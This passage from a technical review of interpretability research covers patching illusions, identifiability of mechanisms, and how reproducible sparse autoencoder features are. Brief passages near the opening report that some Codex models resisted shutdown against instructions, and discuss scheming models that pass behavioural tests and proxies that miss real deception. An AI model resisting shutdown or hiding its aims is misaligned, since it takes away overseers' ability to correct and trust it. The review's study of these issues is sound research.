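Google DeepMind mentions this alternative explanation but doubts it. In general, it recommends that researchers keep looking for flaws in their own proxies and test them on different data. For example, a lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching statements such as "I should lie now" but miss real deception. The team also counts successful prediction as a proxy task, so its approach allows testing explanations. Its account of shutdown resistance shows why researchers need more than one test. Palisade, another group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after receiving the instruction that had worked on Gemini.

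Both sides therefore want tests under new conditions. Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to state the assumptions under which only one explanation fits the evidence. They say that SAE probes failed on new data because the training data didn't determine which latents should carry over. That is plausible, but they diagnosed the failure after it happened, and a correct prediction would be more persuasive. The ordinary probe for harmful intent is harder for them to explain, since it worked on new jailbreaks although nobody had established what its direction represents. They could fairly reply that classification is the least demanding task on their list, and that the team testing the probe chose the "new" jailbreaks itself.

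### When there is no good proxy

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, defends the goal of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that understanding matters most when behaviour can't settle the question. A model scheming against its developers and a trustworthy one may act identically in every test, so a behavioural proxy could not tell them apart. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger would show at once that several assumptions were wrong.

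Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, and he says many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

Gao argues that ambitious research does get feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from a written explanation and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also test strictly whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests, which he takes to mean there is plenty of room to measure progress. He cites the fall in circuit size from more than two dozen whole attention heads for the indirect-object task to about six channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to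 get the smaller circuits.

A sceptical commenter argues that full understanding is impossible because a capable model contains too much detail for any person to hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model changes the answer. If a well-supported answer is enough, it is unclear how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one. The commenter still wants the research to continue, partly because it may apply to very different future systems.

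When only very poor proxies are available, Google DeepMind usually advises waiting until models are advanced enough to provide better ones. This is hard to reconcile with Gao's position, since a model that can hide its aims may be both the first good test case and the first dangerous one. The team replies that complete reverse engineering still looks far off. SAEs leave large errors that show no sign of disappearing, and other components compensate when researchers remove one. Models that are interpretable by design show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete. The team calls ambitious research one bet among several and would judge it, like everything else, by results on tasks.

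### Goals and facts

Some of this disagreement is about goals. Nanda's team mainly wants to make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well, and wants its research to be useful within about ten years. A scientist who wants to understand networks for their own sake has less reason to start from a safety problem, although the team thinks any theory should be tested objectively.

One commenter on the team's post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their discoveries by working backwards from a use. The team admits that this may be right and that its own members disagree about how much undirected research to do. It replies that curiosity-driven research already attracts more researchers than its value justifies. People can accept this reply about how to divide the field's effort and still agree with Gao about how valuable understanding would be.

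Other disagreements are factual. On the tasks tested so far, simple methods usually beat SAEs when the concept is known, and better labels have narrowed but not closed the gap in steering. These results don't settle whether networks have natural units, since a poor method could miss units that exist. When AGI will arrive is also a factual question, and the team says it particularly values work that would help if AGI arrived within two to five years.

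The most important factual question may be where dangerous behaviour comes from. Google DeepMind suspects that networks have some readable structure that drives most of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules that also affects performance. Partial understanding and good proxies could be enough if dangerous behaviour depends on the readable structure. If it depends on the tail, current pragmatic methods could miss it, and ambitious methods would have to explain far more than they do now. Researchers could start to find out by repeating the hidden-goal experiment without giving the teams training documents to search.

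## Whether an intervention can single out one mechanism

Two mechanisms can produce the same outputs on every test so far but different outputs on the next prompt, so anyone who wants to predict a model's behaviour needs to know which one it has. Interventions are a less reliable way to find out than they once seemed. Since 2023, researchers have found interventions that change a model's output just as a hypothesis predicts even though the hypothesis is probably false. They have also found small networks in which thousands of rival explanations pass the same test.

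The problem is identifiability, meaning whether the evidence and assumptions leave only one answer. When several remain, Joshi and colleagues describe them as an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart with the available ways of interacting with the model. Evidence can identify the right class without identifying the right hypothesis within it. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't show which one is magnetised, but a magnet will.

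The OR gate from the discussion of patching shows the same thing in a network. When A and B are both 1, removing either one alone leaves the output at 1. A component that always outputs 1 would give the same results, so "A OR B" and "always 1" belong to the same equivalence class until someone removes A and B together. Repeating the single removals on more prompts would reduce sampling variance but would not distinguish them.

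### A patch that opens a new path

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a patch can succeed by using a path through the network that is normally inactive. Suppose a layer has two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the output is simply $h_2$. The first is 1 when the input has some property and −1 when it doesn't, but it has no effect on the rest of the network. The second is 0 on every input, so the output is always 0, although changing $h_2$ would change it.

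Take a source with the property, $h_s = (1, 0)$, and a base without it, $h_b = (-1, 0)$. Patching along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

$$h' = h_b + \big((h_s - h_b)\cdot v\big)\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

Patching along the diagonal changes the output from 0 to 1, while patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone would leave it at 0. The diagonal patch has this effect because it picks up the difference between the inputs from $h_1$ and passes it to $h_2$. A researcher who saw only the result might conclude that the network represents the property along the diagonal and uses it there, although the output does not normally depend on the property.

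Makelov and colleagues also built a toy network that turns a number $x$ into the activations $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Only the third activation normally carries the input to the output. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the activations from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes 5. Patching the third activation also gives 5, so we can't tell from the output alone which patch used the network's normal route.

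Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small, using the task about Mary and John. The name movers depend on information about which name came first, which earlier heads send them through the residual stream. An MLP layer sits between the two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for name order in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

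| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, all activations | −8 | 0.0 |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP, learned direction without its unread part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Residual stream, all activations | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream, learned direction without its unread part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

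A reduction of 100% would leave the model favoring neither name. The "unread part" of a direction is the part that the MLP's output matrix, or the name movers' queries for the residual stream, multiplies to zero. Removing this part eliminated most of the effect in the MLP but made little difference in the residual stream, which suggests that the model uses the residual-stream direction.

The most telling result is that replacing all the MLP's activations with natural values from the other sentence slightly strengthened the original answer, while replacing just one direction removed almost half the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel. They doubt it, partly because they expect similar directions in every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part.

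### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that a direction isn't false just because the next layer doesn't read a large part of it. Earlier layers produce variation in many directions, and the next layer need not read all of it, so even a good direction can have an unread part.

They illustrate this with the toy network's third activation. Both sides accept (0, 0, 1) as the right direction for it. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the component of (0, 0, 1) along them is (0, 0.4, 0.2). According to Wu and colleagues, patching from 5 into 1 with that component alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the right direction would fail the test.

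But this result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, which makes the output 5, so the right direction passes. The false direction also passes, because its readable part lies along (0, 2, 1) too. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test is unreliable in the toy network, though not for the reason they give. In GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers instead of one, the test did distinguish the two learned directions.

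Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They interpret a patch that flips 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and point out that they reached about 85% in their own work on Alpaca. The logit measure can also exaggerate a patch's effect. If a model gives one of two names a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the measured reduction is about 50%, although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the measure in their original paper, arguing that models often spread a signal over several components, so three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

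A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall, is easier to criticise because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, so its success doesn't show how the model recalls facts. They want researchers to train on many examples and test on different ones.

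The two sides mostly agree on the measurements for the name task. When Wu and colleagues repeated that experiment, they flipped 4% of answers by patching the MLP and 70% by patching the residual stream. The two sides disagree over what to call the MLP result, and neither a successful patch nor an unread part is enough to decide that.

### Linking two directions that the model does use

The toy examples rely on activations that are unread or always zero, but avoiding such directions isn't enough to prevent the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a patch can also link two directions that the model uses for unrelated purposes.

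The researchers first tried to find an algorithm that no competent model of English should have, in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. "The man next to the counter" would take "is", and "the woman next to the counter" would take "are". A language model has some directions that distinguish men from women and others that affect the number of the verb. In Pythia-1b, a small open model, the researchers found a map that linked these directions, so that swapping the supposed gender variable strongly affected the model's choice of verb.

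Rotations were less successful, and the earlier two-activation network shows why. The source and base differed by 2 along $h_1$, and the diagonal patch moved $h_2$ by only 1. No other direction could transfer more than half the gap. Other linear maps can stretch the activations as well as rotate them. Suppose the map is

$$\phi(h_1, h_2) = (5h_1 + h_2,\ h_1).$$

The base becomes (−5, −1) and the source becomes (5, 1). Swapping in the source's first coordinate gives (5, −1), and undoing the map gives (−1, 10). So $h_2$ changes from 0 to 10, while $h_1$ stays the same. The team's own maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations, since they rotated the activations and then applied a linear map to just two coordinates.

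The same method that produced the implausible result about gender and verbs also produced a plausible one. Llama 3.1 8B solves more than 99% of two-digit additions, and a published benchmark suggests that the model stores whether to carry a one. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the new maps found it in the residual stream. Replacing its value in 27 + 64 with the value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, changed the answer from 91 to 81, as the algorithm predicts.

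Sutter, Yao and colleagues then moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space the map had found. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the perpendicular one. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions were aligned. Removing the two dimensions lowered accuracy on additions from 99.1% to only 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. The team could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts that have nothing to do with carrying, so its success with 10 is weak evidence that the model carries this way.

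They also proved that a suitable linear map always exists when one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. These results show that the successful swaps didn't locate a carry variable in Llama, though it may still have one.

### Networks that compensate for damage

The small loss from removing the two dimensions is only suggestive, because other parts of the model might have compensated, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda in which the amount of compensation varied between inputs.

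Suppose a head adds 2.0 to a logit difference. If a researcher removes it and later heads compensate by adding 1.4, the difference falls by only 0.6. If the researcher also holds the later heads at their ordinary values, it falls by the full 2.0. Both figures are correct, since the 2.0 is what the head contributes in an ordinary run and the 0.6 is how much the model depends on having it. A small effect from ordinary ablation could therefore mean that the component is unused, or that it is important but has a good backup.

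Experiments on zebra finches can mislead in the opposite direction. Hu and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Otchy and colleagues in which temporarily silencing a brain region disrupted singing at once, but birds recovered their song after permanent destruction of the same region. The temporary silencing had made the region look indispensable because it also disturbed the circuits that received its signals. The comparison with networks is loose, since the birds needed time to recover while a network compensates within a single run, but in both cases the measured effect includes the response of everything downstream.

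Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what operation a component performs, then predict where removing it should and should not have an effect. For the head in the example, a researcher could predict that removing it will make particular later heads more active, while removing an unused head should not affect them.

### Locating a fact and editing it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used activation patching to find where a model stores facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and then changed a fact by editing the weights of one MLP layer. If patching finds where a fact is stored, the success of an edit should depend on choosing that place. But Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues in which such edits also worked in layers where the fact was supposedly not stored.

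They explain this by comparing an edit with a patch. The edit replaces the layer's output matrix $W$ with $W + ab^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. Patching along $v$ changes the activation $x$ instead. The two add the following amounts to the layer's output:

$$\text{edit: } (b\cdot x)\,a, \qquad\qquad \text{patch: } (v\cdot x_s - v\cdot x)\,Wv,$$

where $x_s$ is the activation on the source. Both measure the activation along one direction and write the result along another. An edit can therefore connect a direction that recognises the Eiffel Tower to one that produces "Rome", even in a layer that plays no part in recalling where the tower is.

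To test this, Makelov and colleagues approximated edits to GPT-2 XL with interventions on a single direction. The edits and interventions were very similar in layers 20 to 35. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that $W$ ignores, the interventions almost completely stopped working, and their score fell below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer.

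The edit is meant to change the model, so this isn't a flaw in it. But a successful edit doesn't show that the original fact was stored in that layer.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list all the explanations of a large model that would pass a test, so Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to try. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

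They began by running every possible subnetwork with everything else deleted, and found 85 circuits that reproduced the full network perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has an activation of 0 when both are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. It looks like an OR gate with a cut-off of 0.5 and an AND gate with a cut-off of 1.5. They kept every set of labels that was consistent throughout the circuit, which left an average of about 536 sets per circuit and 45,543 in total.

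They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm. XOR can be written as "at least one input is true, but not both", or as "the first is true without the second, or the second without the first". Including more complicated versions, 56 formulas with up to three levels of gates express XOR. The team used interchange interventions to test two algorithms against groups of neurons in this network. Both reached 100% accuracy, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to the network.

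Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce them further. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

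These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one redundant neuron count as separate explanations. Deleting everything outside a circuit in one fixed way is also the lenient kind of test that Bushnaq and colleagues criticised, and XOR has only four combinations of inputs. The finding that two different algorithms both passed every swap is harder to dismiss. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different account.

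### Maps that do the computing

One difficulty is that the map between a network and an algorithm can itself perform part of the algorithm's computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives the example of a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Suppose a system stores $D_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$, the final answer, which it computes in one step and then copies to the output. If we define $B_2$ as whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree, then $B_2$ is true exactly when the second pair matches. The same system, described with $D_1$ and $B_2$, appears to check each pair and then compare the results.

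The new description loses no information and correctly predicts the effects of interventions, provided the interventions are translated too. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't reveal where a network represents each variable. A stricter definition gives each variable a separate block of activations, but this helps little if researchers can first transform the activations however they like.

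A 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows that unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any algorithm to any network, given four assumptions. Different inputs must produce different activations, it must be possible to list the inputs, every layer must be able to produce every output, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. The map can then work like a lookup table that, after a swap, returns an activation that produces the required answer.

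The theorem also assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover untrained models. The evidence about untrained models comes from the experiments on the Mary and John task, which used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex map fitted it almost perfectly throughout training. In practice, the maps didn't fit one algorithm for the object-comparison task, which stayed near 50%. The team attributes this to a map that was too small.

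Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. An early answer required only that there be some mapping under which the system's states follow the steps of the computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* recounts how "triviality arguments" persuaded many people that this was too permissive. David Chalmers proposed that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. The work on nonlinear maps suggests that this requirement is still too weak without limits on how researchers choose the parts.

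### Ways to narrow the choice

One response is to allow only simple maps. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's ability during training. But the carry example shows that even a linear map can find a false variable. Researchers could also fit the same kind of map to a nonsense algorithm, much as Hewitt and Liang gave probes a control task, and count only how much more accurate the map is for the proposed algorithm.

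Another approach is to try more kinds of intervention. Moving activations across the whole two-dimensional space showed a problem with the carry variable that swaps alone had not revealed. Removing components in combination can expose backups, and holding later components fixed separates a component's own contribution from their response to its removal. Makelov and colleagues also recommend patching the residual stream, because no earlier component can bypass it at that token. This is sensible but insufficient, since the false gender and carry variables were both in the residual stream.

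Wu and colleagues emphasise testing on new data, which catches maps that have memorised their examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested a nonlinear map on names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. However, the suspicious MLP direction in GPT-2 kept its effect on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. The false gender variable also worked on a separate test set. If one direction reliably separates the inputs and another reliably controls the output, a patch that joins them will also generalise.

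Finally, researchers could accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions. If two accounts of a network agree about everything anyone might do with it, there is little reason to choose between them. The accounts of addition in Llama, however, make different predictions. If the two dimensions hold the carry that the model uses, removing them should spoil many sums unless something else compensates, whereas a false variable could be removed harmlessly. Joshi and colleagues' approach seems the most practical here, because researchers using it check whether the remaining equivalence class is narrow enough for the task. They can only judge this if they know which assumptions a result depends on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose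 Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to state these assumptions, including any assumption that a patch hasn't activated a dormant path.

### A test with a known answer

A blind test could settle the dispute, at least for a given kind of network. One team would build networks that solve a task in a known way and add decoy directions. Some decoys would separate the inputs but play no part in the task. Others would be able to change the answer but normally respond to something else. Other teams would then look for the real mechanism using a procedure fixed in advance. If they reliably accepted it and rejected the decoys, even as the networks grew larger and the decoys harder to spot, interventions could single out a mechanism in networks of that kind. If they kept accepting decoys, researchers would have to limit their claims to an equivalence class of mechanisms that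 the procedure can't tell apart.

Mechanisms that people build may be easier to find than those that arise in training, so the same procedure would also have to work on an ordinary model. Addition in Llama is a good test case because it already has rival explanations. Supporters of each could fit their account to the same swaps, then publish predictions for interventions that neither had used, such as removing the supposed carry variable while holding later layers fixed. Removing it should produce answers that are wrong by ten if the model uses it to carry, and should make almost no difference if it doesn't.

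## Whether the same units reappear when the analysis is repeated

Before asking which account of a mechanism is right, researchers can more simply check whether the same units reappear when they repeat the analysis. They keep the network fixed and change only the dictionary size, the random seed or the sample of prompts, so any difference in the results comes from the analysis. Neurons always reappear because the architecture fixes them, but SAE latents and circuits often don't. The size of the problem depends a good deal on how researchers count.

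### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, for the same layer of GPT-2 small. In a method they call stitching, they add one latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure how the smaller SAE's reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, which is now added to the reconstruction twice.

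In the two smallest SAEs, adding a latent from the larger one to the smaller one usually lowered the error if the latent's cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. Of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, 657 met this condition. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it, and the smaller SAE did noticeably worse on text where this latent was active. So small SAEs do miss some features, as Bricken and colleagues had expected.

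The other latents are harder to reconcile with the idea that dictionary size only sets the level of detail. Some are narrower versions of a single latent in the smaller dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. Others resemble several of the smaller dictionary's latents. In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, the sparsity penalty favours nine latents for the combinations over six for the separate properties. The "blue square" direction is the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions, rescaled to length one, so its cosine with each is 0.71. In the larger dictionary, "blue" would be spread over three latents, and ablating any of them would also remove a shape.

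Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of another SAE's latents. A meta-SAE with only six latents, trained on the nine coloured shapes, could rebuild "blue square" as 0.71 times "blue" plus 0.71 times "square". The one they trained on GPT-2 latents had 2,304 latents and described 49,152 directions, using about four latents for each. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

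The meta-SAE result is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries have parts in common, but weaker evidence about what those parts are. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. It also split a latent for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, and the last looks more like an association than a component. Researchers still had to choose the meta-SAE's size, which is as arbitrary a choice as the size of the original dictionary.

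Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend a version of the original hope. They assume that activations are sums of a few features from a long fixed list. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too short for the whole list should recover the most common features, and a longer one should keep those and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match at every larger size tested. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. When they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, different collections mostly had no directions in common and never shared more than 15%. Some broad features disappeared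 at intermediate SAE sizes and returned at larger ones. The theory had predicted this, and simple splitting would not explain it.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The uniqueness theorem behind the theory assumes that features occur in many combinations and at varying strengths. Coloured shapes violate that assumption because every input has exactly one colour and one shape, both at full strength. A "blue square" latent can therefore reconstruct a blue square without loss, though it could not reconstruct something faintly blue and strongly square. How many combinations a real model's dictionary contains may depend on how independently the model's features vary, which probably differs between subjects. The theory also requires the number of active latents to be about right. Even in the favourable experiment, three in ten latents did not persist.

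### Retraining with a new seed

Changing only the seed is a purer test because the dictionary's design stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed.

Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers used an algorithm to match them one-to-one across the two SAEs, maximizing the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They ran it once on the decoder directions, which the latents add to the reconstruction, and once on the encoder directions, which determine when the latents are active. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

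Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents by this rule. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Comparing more seeds increased the share of latents with a match only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

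Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only that description predicted where it was active with 86.5% accuracy. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was 0.10. A single SAE probably misses interpretable latents that training with another seed would have produced.

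Gerasimov and colleagues found a higher rate of reappearance. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the residual stream of GPT-2, took one as a reference, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

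### Why the figures differ

The matching rule probably accounts for much of the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, so a latent could match one that adds the same vector but responds to different text. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied both rules to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. In one set-up, 48% of latents matched under the decoder rule and fewer than 2% under the stricter rule. Both of the other teams found that it hardly matters whether each latent is matched to a partner of its own or to its nearest neighbour.

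Dictionary size also matters. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, and the GPT-2 SAEs had half as many latents as the Pythia SAEs and an eighth as many as the Llama SAEs. The SAEs' location in the network is a less likely explanation. Paulo and Belrose worked mainly on MLP outputs, but when they compared MLP and residual-stream SAEs in GPT-2, the MLP latents overlapped more. Working on MLP outputs should therefore have raised their figures, as should their longer training. Running both rules on the same SAEs would show how much of the gap remains.

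A cosine of 0.7 is also a generous standard for calling two latents the same. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives a formula for the difference between what two latents add to a layer. As a fraction of the first latent's squared contribution, it is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how closely the two latents are active on the same tokens (1 for perfect agreement), and $r$ is the overall strength of the second latent divided by that of the first. If a pair is at the cut-off, $c = 0.7$, and the two latents are always active together ($\rho = 1$) and equally strong ($r = 1$), the difference is $1 + 1 - 1.4 = 0.6$. Changing their relative strength reduces it to 0.51 at best, when $r = 0.7$. Two latents can therefore count as a match and still differ by about half of what one of them contributes.

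In two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, Li ablated a latent, separately ablated its partner from another seed, and compared the changes in the model's final output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when he shuffled the partners or used an SAE whose directions had stayed random, so the successes aren't due to chance. But researchers who rely on ablating a latent can't tell from the cosine alone, which is what most studies report, whether its pair would pass.

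### Whether the unstable latents matter

Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence that the latents that change between runs do almost nothing, in which case researchers might be able to ignore the instability. Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable latents still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of those for stable latents.

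They also found that the unstable latents of one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those of another, which is consistent with each run dividing the same subspace differently. They showed that this can happen by building artificial data from 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in a single plane. Across seeds, SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear, because the unstable latents effectively filled about 60% of the available dimensions. Any two subspaces that large will overlap a lot, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence than agreement between two planes would be.

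Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. Over the whole dictionary, important latents were slightly more reproducible than others, but at the top of the ranking the pattern reversed in seven of the ten models tested. In the five worst affected, two runs shared only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important latents, compared with 47% to 63% of all latents. Researchers often choose which latents to study from the top of such a ranking.

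The cause is that a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values at certain tokens. In the middle layers of these models, one direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance. To see why this upsets an SAE, let that direction be $(1, 0)$ and the activation $(12, 0)$. One latent along $(1, 0)$ with value 12 rebuilds it. So do two latents along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with value 10, because their sideways parts cancel:

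$$10\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 10\,(0.6,\ -0.8) = (12,\ 0).$$

Two latents along $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ with value 7.5 would do equally well, as would infinitely many other pairs. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active latents, which doesn't favor any of these pairs, so the seed determines which one it learns. Removing one latent of the earlier pair leaves $(6, -8)$. The model then receives a large sideways push where there should be none, which makes the latent look vitally important. Delisle and Tan confirmed that the latent's sideways part causes the damage, since removing that part alone reproduced at least 88% of the harm in the four models they checked.

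The same example helps to explain why SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on the size of the activations are more stable. The penalty is 12 for the single latent and 20 and 15 for the two pairs, so training favours the single latent whatever the seed. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that reappeared rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised that share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Neither change makes the whole dictionary reproducible. With the dominant direction removed, two runs still shared only 44% to 68% of all their latents.

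### What consistency costs

Other ways to make SAEs agree usually cost something. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained (%) | In at least 95% of runs (%) | In at most 5% of runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a size penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 5.3 |
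| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |
| TopK trained at several sparsity levels | 64 | 87.6 | 71.6 | 2.8 |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold per latent | 58 | 88.4 | 62.0 | 3.4 |

The most reproducible design left about 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with about 11% for ordinary TopK with a similar number of active latents. JumpReLU lost less reconstruction accuracy, but many of its latents still appeared in some runs and not in others. Longer training reduced the share of TopK latents that almost never reappeared, but that share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

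Jedryszek and Crook tried a penalty on the SAE's weights instead. In SAEs for Pythia 70M, it raised the share of latents that met the strict matching rule from under 2% to about 35%. It also left about 90% of the latents dead, with only 1,699 of 16,384 surviving in one case. The comparison covers only surviving latents, so they suspect that much of the gain may come from having a smaller dictionary. Steering with the surviving latents worked about twice as often (13.0% of the time against 6.3%), but this result excludes more than a third of the surviving latents they sampled, which had no usable description.

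Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled latents from many runs, removed duplicates, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and trained the resulting dictionary a little further. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, but producing it required training several SAEs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with a search for the best sparse description of each activation, and reports more consistent dictionaries in both vision and language models. The search solves a small optimisation problem for each activation, whereas an SAE needs only one matrix multiplication and a nonlinearity. Researchers who can train only one SAE may still be able to identify which latents are unlikely to reappear. Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that statistics from a single TopK run, which take little compute, predict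 which latents will reappear, and that latents with many close neighbours do so more often than isolated ones.

Agreement between runs is useful only if it comes from the network. The easiest way to get it is to use the same seed every time, which has happened by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they suspect that this explains an earlier finding of closely matching latents in neighbouring layers. PCA also returns the same directions every time it runs on the same data, but few people would call those directions the network's parts. Peng and colleagues' test on different collections of text is more demanding, since PCA did badly on it.

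### Resampling the prompts behind a circuit

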